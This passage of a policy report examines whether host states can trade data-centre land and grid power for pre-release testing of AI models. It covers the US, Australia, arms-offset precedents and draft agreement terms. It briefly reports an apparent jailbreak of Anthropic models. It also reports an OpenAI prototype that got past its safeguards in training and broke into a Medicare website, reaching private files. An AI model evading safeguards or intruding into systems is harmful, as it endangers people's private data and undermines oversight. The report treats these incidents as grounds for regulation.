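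The order also covers only the danger of hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceives its supervisors, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. This fits the order's purpose, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes mainly as strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

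On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that it consisted of cybersecurity tests and that the government was inviting developers to take part but not requiring it.

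The next day, representatives of more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House. According to 高, officials told them that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would be exempt for now, and that only the companies at the meeting would receive the details. Participants were still discussing whether to meet again, so the framework may have been less final than the White House suggested. No single official was in charge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had still not published the framework.

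Outsiders therefore can't tell what a participating developer has promised or what would count as breaking the promise, and even the threshold for taking part is classified.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the June order. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the model as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department issued the order against foreign access that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all customers.

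The export control directive applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing crosses a border. According to RUSI, the government cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic over an apparent jailbreak, a way of getting round the models' safeguards. The models became available again on 1 July.

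Meanwhile, OpenAI showed the government its plans for releasing GPT-5.6 and what the models could do, and the government asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners that the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a news report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

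In both cases the government influenced when the public could use a model.

### Is it licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until the government approves it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has such a system in practice, because the government sets the standard and helps decide who gets early access and when the public gets access. It considers these steps licensing only in combination. It also regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that might refuse a later request.

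Others across the political spectrum reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order's voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the delay to GPT-5.6 settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk.

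The administration says the system is voluntary. Under the June order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a new law or an existing power, and that the courts would have stopped it. On this view, a developer could lawfully decline to take part. The government's existing power to control exports, which it had just used, weakens this defence.

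The timing complicates both positions, because the June episodes took place before the framework was created in August. Reddy wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two models, but Anthropic was under an export control directive and OpenAI was responding to a request. These cases are evidence of how the administration behaved when it was worried about a model, but much weaker evidence of how the framework has worked since.

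"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back a finished product until the government was satisfied. It describes the overall system less well, since licensing normally involves published standards, a deadline for decisions and some way to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the harsher suggestion that the action against Anthropic had more to do with the company's dispute with the government over military uses of Claude than with fear of the model.

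Some critics object to the lack of rules rather than to government power itself. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to set limits on such actions and let companies challenge them in court.

### Which tools produced access

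The United States gained no model access through infrastructure incentives, because Biden's lease terms never took effect. The government revoked the offer before it could learn whether companies would accept, so the outcome isn't evidence that they would have refused. It also needed a bargain less than a foreign host would, since the leading Western developers were already under its jurisdiction.

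The developers' own interests best explain the early agreements, which began without an offer of land and continued after the legal duty to share test results ended. The three companies that signed in May 2026 were under more pressure. Since February, they had been able to follow the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, including the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". They may have signed out of caution as well as self-interest.

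The government used its legal power in the June directive, which took two models away from users without giving testers access to one. The directive probably made OpenAI, the next developer to receive a request, more willing to accept it. OpenAI agreed to a delay that it openly disliked, though we can't separate fear of another directive from its wish to stay on good terms with an important customer. As far as is publicly known, the government's earlier agreements with developers had not produced a similar concession.

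A foreign host can keep a model out of its own market, but it can't use American export law, the power that worked in June, to stop a company from serving customers everywhere else. RUSI notes that EU law also allows the AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. Few hosts can offer defence contracts as large as America's, or testers who know as much about cyberattacks as the NSA, so most also give developers less self-interested reason to cooperate. They do have sites and electricity, which Washington stopped trying to exchange for testing.

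American policy can also limit what a host gets from its own agreement. Under the June order, US agencies may see a covered model before any other trusted partner and help choose those partners. A foreign testing institute could be chosen, but the order does not guarantee it. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American testers had finished.

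## Australia: from expectations to planned law

Seven months before Britain published its Data Centre Covenant, Australia made data centre builders a similar offer. Federal regulators would prioritise projects that met five "expectations", mostly about energy, water, jobs and the national interest. The offer did not cover the safety of AI models. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website, the government announced its main safety duties for AI developers, which it planned to put into law.

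### Five expectations and one reward

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), published on 23 March, apply to new and expanded data centres, except small ones.

| Expectation | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| National interest | Protect sensitive data, prepare for disruption, control who enters the site and its systems |
| Energy | Add clean power or storage to offset demand, pay a share of network costs, help at peak times |
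| Water | Use little drinking water, pay a share of costs, report on use |
| Skills | Create well-paid jobs and invest in apprenticeships |
| Research and local capability | Offer computing power to start-ups and researchers on favourable terms, base engineers in Australia, use local suppliers |

Nothing in the text concerns the models that run in a data centre or calls for testing them. The national interest expectation comes closest, but its security requirements cover only sites and data. Under the research expectation, a university might get cheap computing power and use it to study models that anyone can download, but it would gain no right to examine unreleased ones.

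The Australian Government openly describes the arrangement as an exchange. If companies meet the Expectations, it says, "we will prioritise projects in the regulatory approval processes". Regulators will favour the proposals "most closely aligned" with the Expectations, so a company can gain by offering more than its rivals, as in Canada's scored competitions for arms contracts. But Canada writes the winner's promises into the contract, while the Expectations are not binding, contain no numerical targets and set no penalty. They also don't assign anyone to check what a company does after approval, when it has already received its whole reward.

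That reward may be small, because the Expectations set no deadline for a decision and federal approval is only part of what a builder needs. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the state approval routes as fragmented. New South Wales, for instance, classifies large data centres as state significant development, while Victoria commonly sends major proposals to a minister. In March the federal government said only that it would work with the states to bring the Expectations into their procedures.

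### The memoranda with Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in 2026. According to Merchant's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), Microsoft was the first hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) to formally align with the Expectations, and it also committed to further investment in AI and cloud capacity. Merchant treats the Expectations as evidence that the government already uses approvals to influence investment, but gives no example of a project that regulators approved sooner because of them.

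It is also unclear how much Microsoft changed its plans. Microsoft's cloud already runs part of GovAI, the platform that provides AI to Australian government agencies, so the company had good reasons to invest and to please ministers whatever the approvals process offered. Microsoft would have been a sensible company to ask for testing access, because it develops models as well as running data centres and agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models in the United States. There is no similar commitment in Merchant's account of the Australian memorandum.

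Anthropic's memorandum is a separate document, and Merchant calls it Australia's first with an AI developer. It covers safety collaboration, the sharing of economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. "Safety collaboration" need not include testing unreleased models. Merchant describes the infrastructure part as only forecasting, and reports no site, grid connection or approval that depends on the safety work. Like Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, it seems to cover safety and infrastructure without offering one in exchange for the other.

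Merchant considers the Anthropic memorandum weaker than Britain's three agreements with developers, because the British agreements commit each company to deploying AI in government. Australia is also at a disadvantage in testing, partly because it has less money. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* tasks the new institute with evaluating emerging AI capabilities. The institute's budget is A$7.5 million a year, while Britain's AISI has £66 million, or about A$132 million. If a developer handed over an unreleased model, Australia would have far fewer people than Britain to examine it.

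### Merchant's plan to bargain for access

Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published her plan on 20 August. She argues that Australia can't afford to develop its own frontier models, which would cost about US$500 billion by one estimate she cites. It will therefore keep depending on the United States, and she thinks it should bargain over the terms. She wants Australia to have models as capable as those available to Americans at home, and enough capacity in Australia for inference (the computing needed to run a finished model) to handle sensitive work.

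Data centres on Australian soil do not guarantee either. In OpenAI's A$7 billion partnership with the Australian company NEXTDC, for example, NEXTDC owns the building, but OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure. Merchant proposes that Australia negotiate in three layers.

| Negotiating partner | What Australia would seek |
|---|---|
| US government | A technology agreement that names access to frontier AI as a priority and exempts Australia from export controls on models |
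| US developers | Full-strength models for government, prompt access to new releases and fair treatment of Australian customers |
| US data centre companies | Guaranteed capacity, continuity and prices for sensitive uses |

The agreement with Washington would address the problem South Korea faced when it bought the F-35 before knowing which technology licences it would get. Merchant's precedent is AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, under which Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, allowing defence trade without licences. She also wants the agreement to stand alone, because the United States tied its technology deal with Britain to unrelated trade issues and so kept a way to suspend it.

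Australia would negotiate with data centre companies, offering land, energy and stable planning approvals in exchange for computing capacity. It would write the conditions into national standards that the government was then preparing. This part of the plan is practical because it asks the companies for something they control, rather than for their customers' models.

### Is Australia's hosting worth enough?

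Merchant judges an asset's bargaining value by three tests. The asset must be critical, meaning other parts of the AI supply chain cannot work without it; hard to replace, meaning the United States cannot redesign its technology to avoid needing it; and scarce, meaning there are few other places to get it.

Data centres pass the first two tests, but Merchant concludes that Australia's present hosting position is not scarce. American hyperscalers have disclosed commitments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia. Australia's share is less than a quarter of that total, which excludes Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which also host large facilities. A company that disliked Australia's conditions could serve much of the region from elsewhere.

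Merchant's remedy is for Australia to host the training of American frontier models, which requires more trust than running finished ones. Australia has land, sunshine and a long record of hosting sensitive American facilities, such as the intelligence base at Pine Gap, while grid connections in Virginia can take four to seven years. Merchant names Canada as the closest rival. The Carnegie Endowment's calculation put Canada, but not Australia, among the five most attractive locations, which is a serious problem for the plan. She thinks the first country to become a training hub will keep the advantage for decades, so Australia would have to act before it had much to bargain with.

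Training in Australia would also bring unreleased models into the country, where testers would most like to have them. But Merchant argues that Australia can be trusted partly because it would not use its jurisdiction over the data centres against American interests, and imposing a compulsory test that the US government opposed would do exactly that.

In her account of "cooperative leverage", she argues that a close ally gains influence by being indispensable, and that threatening to withhold its assets would be incoherent. This is in tension with making approvals conditional, which requires a government to be willing to refuse some. Australia could reconcile the two by being firm with companies and accommodating towards Washington, but a large American company that was refused approval would probably complain to its own government.

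Most of the plan concerns access to use models, not access to test them. It presents testing as a service Australia could offer the United States. Because American agencies can get broader testing elsewhere, Merchant would limit the Australian AI Safety Institute to national security evaluations, drawing on the country's intelligence agencies and their experience in cyber operations. Testers would need access to models for this work, so Australia might gain some access by offering it. However, that access would suit American priorities and might not extend to a question that worried Australians more.

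The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a different bargain, made with the company that trains the model. The company would get a permit if it paid a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, complied with the Expectations and met other conditions in the national interest. In return, it would get certainty that copyright did not restrict its training, and help getting power sooner. The permit would apply directly to the developer and could require testing. It would not affect developers that train their models abroad.

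### From voluntary expectations to standards

In July 2026 the government decided to replace the voluntary system. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced Australian Standards for AI that would impose legal duties on large data centres. Operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and cut their power use when the grid needed it. The government also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to coordinate the work. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the government planned to introduce a bill in early 2027.

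National Cabinet, in which the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, backed the plan in August. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* noted that the law would also include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", though it was unclear what those were.

The September consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), *Getting it right* (2026), includes a section on security and safety in its chapter on conditions for AI training. According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), the proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and companies that train advanced models in Australia. Those companies would have to meet minimum safety and security requirements and report certain incidents to federal authorities. The government didn't draw much attention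 to the safety proposals. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, which invited public responses by 9 October, lists topics including energy, water, skills and the size of data centre the rules should cover, but not model safety.

This was the closest Australia came to combining infrastructure incentives with safety commitments, because the same framework promised companies faster approvals. But the safety conditions depended on where a company trained its models, so they apparently would not have applied to a company that only ran finished models in Australia. Merchant says the country now aims to become a hub for this kind of work, known as inference, for the Asia-Pacific.

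The move to law also changes the purpose of faster approvals. Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* describes the planned framework as streamlined approvals in exchange for mandatory conditions on sustainability. If every large data centre must meet the conditions, a company no longer earns priority by volunteering to meet them. The government instead offers faster approvals to the whole industry to make the new duties easier to accept.

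### The agent in the Medicare system

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance system. The site publishes health statistics, but The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the model reached a section holding private files. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The company has said the intrusion was unintentional.

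OpenAI was also involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, but its stake in the country evidently did not lead it to alert a senior official quickly. If OpenAI knew of the intrusion in June, a reporting deadline with a penalty might have helped. If it did not notice until September, a deadline that started at discovery would have made no difference, and Australia would have needed better monitoring inside the company. As with the Hugging Face attack, a test before release would probably have come too late, but a duty to control models during development might have helped.

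The government commissioned a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents that AI agents cause. Others concern criminal law, including options for an offence of failing to prevent harm. The government accepted all 18 on 10 November but did not release the review's findings, so the public cannot check how well the recommendations address what went wrong.

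### What the government announced in November

Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to very little. But on the same day the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further and announced a new regulator and a set of duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to:

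- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

The regulator could impose significant penalties for breaches. Lexie White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their frameworks for managing them.

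A duty to allow independent evaluation may give the government less access than it seems to. Depending on how the bill defines this duty, a developer might comply by letting an outside group such as METR examine a model after release, without giving Australian officials any access. To match what AISI receives in Britain, the law would have to require access before release and name the government's own institute as an evaluator, or at least give the institute the results. It would also have to specify whether evaluators get models without safeguards, because requiring an evaluator to be independent doesn't determine how thorough the evaluation can be.

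The November duties were still only a plan, as were the data centre standards.

| Measure | Position after the November announcement |
|---|---|
| Expectations | Published in March 2026, voluntary |
| Microsoft and Anthropic memoranda | Signed |
| AI Safety Institute and Office of AI | Established |
| Standards for data centres and AI training | Consultation closed, bill planned for early 2027 |
| Regulator and duties for frontier developers | Announced, with no date for a bill |

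EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the November bill had no date. Until parliament passes it, a developer can refuse to let anyone evaluate its models without breaking this law. Australia also has no experience yet of how companies respond to the duties or how firmly the regulator enforces them.

### Why the safety duties went into a law

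The timing suggests that the Medicare intrusion was the main reason for the plan, which White describes as the government's response to it. An approval condition would have been a poor response because it can bind only companies that want to build in Australia, while an AI agent can attack an Australian website from a server anywhere. Companies could also avoid the duty to report intrusions by turning down the incentive, so the government couldn't count on hearing about every serious one.

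The split between data centre operators and developers probably mattered too, since an approval condition on the NEXTDC project would apply first to NEXTDC, not OpenAI. The November plan avoids this problem by tying duties to operating in Australia, so they apply to a developer whether it owns a data centre, rents space in one or serves Australians from abroad.

Australia may also have had too little bargaining power to add safety commitments to what it asked for in return for approvals. Judging by Merchant's figures, companies had other places to build, and ministers already needed concessions on electricity and water to answer local opposition. In a speech on the standards, Albanese warned that trying to legislate for every risk could mean "Australia missing out on investment altogether". By November he was presenting safety rules as part of the public trust that investment required. This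 change was easier to defend after an AI agent had entered a health system. But even before announcing the wider plan, the government had proposed some safety duties for companies that trained models in Australia.

The law will still depend on how much developers value Australian customers. Merchant warns that companies short of computing power may put larger markets first or keep their most capable models out of Australia, and a demanding evaluation would give them another reason to do so. The European Union already has legal powers over developers and can withhold access to a much larger market.

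The US government could also force Australia to choose between enforcing its safety law and using the best models. Suppose parliament requires an evaluation before release, and the White House asks developers to keep new models from foreign testers, as it did with Britain in September 2026. Australia would then have to waive the evaluation or go without the model until the Americans had finished. Merchant's proposed exemption from export controls might not cover an informal request.

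## What the cases have in common and where model access differs from an offset

By December 2026 no government had completed a trade of land or power for model testing. President Biden's offer of federal sites came closest, but President Trump revoked it before anyone built on them. The evidence therefore has to come from bargains that resemble part of the trade. In arms purchases and the Foxconn deal, companies made side promises to governments. In the British and American testing arrangements, developers supplied models even though no land or power depended on it.

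| Case | What the government gave | What companies promised | Who measured it | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, from 2005 | Arms contracts | Business in India worth at least 30% of the price | Defence ministry, later the national auditor | 5% of each year's shortfall | Ministry had accepted 28% of what was due by 2018; claims later passed 90% |
| South Africa, 1999 | $4.8bn of arms orders | Investment, sales and exports | Trade department | Loss of a guarantee, usually 10% | Full credit for a fraction of the required investment |
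| South Korea, 2014 | $6.4bn fighter order | Satellite, technology, local purchases | Arms-buying agency | About $25m for the late satellite, waived | Satellite two years late; Washington refused four technologies |
| Canada, from the 1970s | Arms contracts | Business in Canada equal to the price | Industry department | Usually 10–20% of the shortfall, capped | No reported defaults in 2008–13; additionality unproven |
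| Wisconsin, 2017 | Tax credits, land, roads | $10bn factory, 13,000 jobs | State agency, property valuers | Loss of credits; payments for missing property value | Much smaller factory; state withheld credits, village collected payments |
| UAE, 2025 | Land, power, investment | Computing cluster, use of ChatGPT | Nobody named | None published | Chips arrived slowly; no testing right announced |
| UK Covenant, 2026 | Grid and planning help | Five tests, none on models | Largely unsettled | No extra help | Too new to judge |
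| UK testing, from 2023 | No site or power | Voluntary access to models | AISI | None | Early access from 2024, interrupted in autumn 2026 |
| US federal sites, 2025 | Offer of leases | Memorandum on evaluating models | Commerce Department | Breach of lease for not signing | Revoked before construction |
| US testing, from 2024 | No site or power | Research and testing | CAISI | None known | Survived a change of government |
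| Australia, March 2026 | Priority in federal approvals | Five expectations, none on models | Nobody named | No priority | Government plans to replace it with law |

### Which features went with kept promises

Companies are probably more likely to keep a promise when officials can count what they deliver, judge the offer before choosing a winner, and still have money to withhold. It should also help if the penalty exceeds the cost of complying and the company is legally free to deliver. Canada's contracts have most of these features and the best compliance record. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

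Mount Pleasant had the clearest unit, a sum of money that depended on a property valuation, and Foxconn paid. South Africa also counted in dollars and euros, but its officials could decide how many dollars of credit a project earned. A unit is useful only if the officials awarding it can't inflate it. Officials can also learn little from an accurate count. Canada's industry department already had six commitments to skills training when it set a target of more than five, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. In India, the Public Accounts Committee found that multipliers had yet to produce significant results. It wanted to keep only a multiplier of two for key areas and technologies, according to *Management of Defence Offsets* (Toppo, 2026).

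South Africa did worse than Canada even though it gave offsets a third of each bidder's score, while Canada usually gives them about a tenth. This suggests that scoring promises is not enough. One likely reason is that a winning bidder in South Africa could replace the project that had earned the points with an easier one. Plans also go out of date even when nobody is gaming them. Toppo attributes India's unfulfilled obligations mainly to projects that companies had planned at signing but that never materialised.

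Withholding money protects a government's budget, but it may not produce the promised benefit. Wisconsin withheld tax credits when Foxconn hired too few people, but still did not get the factory it wanted. India could deduct penalties from what it owed for the weapons, but the auditor found it had collected hardly any by May 2019. South Korea gave up its claim because it wanted the satellite.

A government can withhold credit as well as money. *ITB*, the current model contract from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a company half the credit for a "strategic investment" when officials verify the money, and the rest over the following years as the company reports on the project. For another kind of investment, the company loses all its credit if the money leaves the Canadian recipient within three years. South Africa gave up this option when it made credit irrevocable.

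Almost none of these agreements set a penalty larger than the cost of complying, and such penalties were rarest where companies promised to hand over technology. Twenty-one years after India introduced its policy, South Asian Herald reported that seven technology-transfer proposals were under examination. A simpler explanation for much of this record is that companies kept the promises that cost them little.

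The effect of legal freedom is the easiest to trace. Washington refused Lockheed Martin permission to transfer four technologies, and a larger penalty would not have changed the outcome. But Lockheed was legally free to build the satellite and still stopped work on it.

The testing arrangements fit the list worst, because AISI and CAISI obtained unreleased models without a competition, money to withhold or any known penalty. They are also the only cases here in which a developer handed over a model, so they deserve more weight than another arms contract would. Developers had little reason to refuse for most of the time these arrangements were in place, but when the White House gave them a reason in September 2026, at least Anthropic appears to have stopped supplying AISI for a while.

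These cases are too few to establish what makes companies keep their promises. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and only the first five cases in the table involved a binding promise from a company. The features also occur alongside other possible influences. Canada's sellers, for example, often hold several contracts and hope for more. And these cases are well documented because auditors, judges or journalists investigated them, often after something had gone wrong. Offsets that worked without incident, or failed in countries that keep their deals secret, would have left fewer records.

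### Why model access is harder to secure

Delay reduces the value of model access more than the value of an offset. India can move a missed offset obligation into a later year, and a parts order that arrives six months late is still worth nearly as much to the factory that receives it. A safety test that starts after launch has lost much of its value, because the public already has the model.

Ordinary contract procedures are too slow to enforce pre-deployment access. ISED gives a company 60 days to propose a remedy before officials withhold any payment. Under the American order of June 2026, the government would have at most 30 days of access before trusted partners receive a model. A developer could fail to provide access for that whole period and still have a month left to propose a remedy under the Canadian procedure. The depth of access also matters, but it has no natural unit, and nobody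 has worked out how many days of access through a chat window equal one day with the safeguards off.

India could count its 36 Rafales, but testers who receive a model can't easily see what the developer has kept back. They may not know whether the company is using a stronger model internally, or whether it will train this one further before release. The Canadian contract requires a company to open its records within 30 days of a request. That works for purchases because the company can produce an invoice, whereas a developer can't easily prove that it has withheld nothing.

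Developers release major models every few months, while a data centre lasts for many years. Suppose an agreement runs for twelve years, the period in the Carnegie calculation, and the developer releases a major model every four months. The agreement would have to cover 36 models, and at signing nobody could describe more than the first few.

Offsets also run for a long time. Canadian contracts for simulation and training allow an average of 25 years for them, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. But apart from inflation, a dollar of local business means much the same in the last year as in the first, while a definition of "most capable model" or "safeguards removed" may become outdated much sooner.

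Officials would also have to keep pace with developers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that Canadian officials took an average of 107 days to decide whether a proposed activity was eligible for credit. At that speed, a developer could be close to releasing its next model before officials agreed that a test of the last one counted. The auditor also found that Canada's requests to industry had moved away from what its armed forces needed. The defence department had named munitions as a priority, but no request for proposals in the audited period included them.

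A data centre operator that controls no model itself has less power over the developer using its facility than an arms maker has over its suppliers. Canada holds the main contractor responsible for the whole obligation, even when its partners do the work, and tells it to write the necessary consents into its contracts with them. An arms maker can usually insist on such terms because it pays its suppliers, whereas a data centre operator is paid by the developer. The Australian Government addressed its research expectation to providers of large-scale computing, including "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips and cannot give orders to their paying tenants.

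### What makes it easier

Testing is cheap compared with a data centre. AISI's entire budget is £66 million, less than half of what the new 100-megawatt facility in the Carnegie study takes in each month. The developer's other costs are mainly staff time and the risk that a bad result delays a launch, which could cost it far more than the test.

With model access, the government can also find out quickly whether it got what it was promised. Testers know on the due date whether the model has arrived, and within a few weeks whether they had enough access to do their work. In Canada, by contrast, officials took 33 days on average, and in one case 211, just to decide how they would check a company's annual report. South African officials were still defending their figures more than a decade after the arms contracts were signed.

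Developers may want the test results too, whereas an engine maker gains little by giving away its technology. But while a developer will want to hear about a flaw in time to fix it, it may be much less keen for a government to publish it.

Developers also decide on access anew with each release, so a refusal denies the government access to one model but need not end the relationship, as AISI's experience in autumn 2026 showed. The government can respond at the next release if it still has something the company wants. But the developer can refuse at any release, so it could allow ten routine tests and refuse the eleventh, when the model is much more dangerous or a rival is about to launch.

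### When the state removes obstacles instead of paying

A critic could object that offsets are a poor guide because an arms buyer pays the seller, often billions of dollars, and can reasonably ask for something in return. A host state mostly removes obstacles, some created by its own planning rules. The company may feel it owes nothing for that, and the government has no payment from which to deduct a penalty.

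This is partly right, because a host has little left to withhold once a site has permission and electricity. The host may also be unable to deliver its side. The law firm Osborne Clarke's June briefing, *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026), still described grid access as a significant constraint for Britain's AI Growth Zones, with a "circular eligibility problem" unresolved. If a developer's power came two years late, it would have a fair excuse for withholding its models.

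Paying the seller did not make offsets reliable. India, South Africa and South Korea all paid, and all received less than they had bargained for. Wisconsin and the village of Mount Pleasant bought nothing from Foxconn, but both could enforce their terms because Wisconsin had not yet given the benefit and Mount Pleasant had a written claim to a definite sum. A host government could arrange either protection without being a customer.

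Removing an obstacle can also be worth as much to a company as cash. If a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt facility about $550 million, the company should be willing to give something up to avoid the delay. The public gives something up too, because scarce grid capacity that goes to one project is unavailable to another. Governments already make companies compete for this capacity. Britain plans to use powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act to reserve and reallocate connections for strategic sites, according to Bot Mutiny.

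If anything, the objection suggests that the offset record is too optimistic a guide to enforcement. Arms buyers had signed contracts, payments they could reduce and, in most cases, a seller that controlled what it had promised. They still struggled to get anything the seller badly wanted to keep. A host state will usually have less leverage. It is most likely to secure promises that demand little of the developer, such as a routine test of a model the company would like tested anyway, but it has the least need to offer a grid connection in exchange for those.

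## Writing an enforceable agreement, or using law instead

A host state that still wants the trade would need a much firmer agreement than the memoranda Britain and Australia have signed. Suppose a developer wants 300 megawatts for a new site, and the host wants to test the developer's models before release. The main terms might look like this.

| Subject | What the agreement would say |
|---|---|
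| Signatories | The developer and its parent company sign alongside the data centre operator |
| Models | Every model more capable than the last one tested, wherever the developer trains it |
| Time | At least 20 working days of access before release or wide internal use |
| Depth | Versions without safeguards, raw chains of thought, and deeper access if early tests raise concern |
| Power | 100 megawatts at opening, and 100 more after each of the next two completed tests |
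| Verification | An independent evaluator certifies that each test took place on these terms |
| Damages | A fixed sum for each missed test |
| Refusal by the home state | No damages, but the next stage of power waits for access or an agreed substitute |

### Who signs, and for which models

The operator can help enforce an agreement but can't replace the developer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found that cloud providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the customer uses. Without seeing the customer's code and data, they can't confirm that the customer ran a particular safety evaluation.

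If the host insists on the developer's signature, it gives up projects that don't have a tenant yet, which include many in Britain. Some of that investment may never have come anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centre power requests disappear when companies have to pay to make them.

The agreement should define the models by capability instead of by name, using tests that the developer already runs. It could also set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes as easy to measure. The two sides would have to revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

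The duty should also start before public release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Covering models trained in other countries closes a loophole, but some developers will object and choose a host country without this requirement.

### Access and verification

European law already contains a description of deep access that governments could use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission may evaluate models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and any other access the developer's own employees have. Developers must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation,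 and the Commission can make them switch off logs that would show what its testers did.

A host that demanded all of this for every model would probably lose bidders. It could ask for the basic package each time and reserve employee-level access for models that show dangerous abilities in the first week. The 20 days should start once the access works and stop if the host's testers aren't ready. The host would therefore have to pay for staff before the first model arrives.

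An independent evaluator should certify the tests, since a ministry that has announced the deal will want to report success. The same European regulation tells officials to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months. Few evaluators would look fully independent by that standard. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all had agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. A host may have to accept an evaluator with such ties and disclose them publicly, or spend time and money training its own evaluators.

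### Power in stages

Releasing power in stages leaves the government with something valuable to withhold after the site opens, but it also makes the project harder to finance. Companies that borrow often have to secure the money in advance, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that delays can force them to renegotiate a deal or cause it to collapse. A lender will dislike a building whose second and third stages depend on a safety test. The grid capacity the host holds back also earns nothing, and other projects can't use it.

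In a gentler version, the host connects all 300 megawatts but supplies the later stages on interruptible terms, so that the network operator can cut them off at busy times until the developer completes its tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their demand 1 per cent of the time. Interruptions that rare would do the company little harm, so it would readily accept the term but feel little pressure to complete the tests.

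Staging has a legal advantage over damages. English courts won't enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, a standard the UK Supreme Court set in 2015. American courts generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss, and nobody knows how to forecast the loss from a missed safety test. Under a staged agreement, a developer that misses a test hasn't yet earned the next 100 megawatts, and withholding them is easier to defend in court than charging $100 million in damages.

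### When the home state refuses

The agreement should excuse a developer from providing access only if the developer's government issues a written legal order. An informal request, like the one the White House made in September 2026, would not be enough. Under such an order, the developer owes no damages, but the host withholds the next stage of power until the developer provides either access or a substitute agreed in advance. The substitute could be the results of the home government's own tests, or a promise not to launch the model in the host country until the host has tested it. If the developer provides neither access nor a substitute within six months, the host can offer the capacity to someone else.

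This term keeps the host from ending up like South Korea, which paid in full for technology that Washington then refused to license. But the term could also leave 100 megawatts idle for half a year because of another government's decision, and the host's own citizens might wait longer for a new model. Some companies will see a risk they can't control and build elsewhere.
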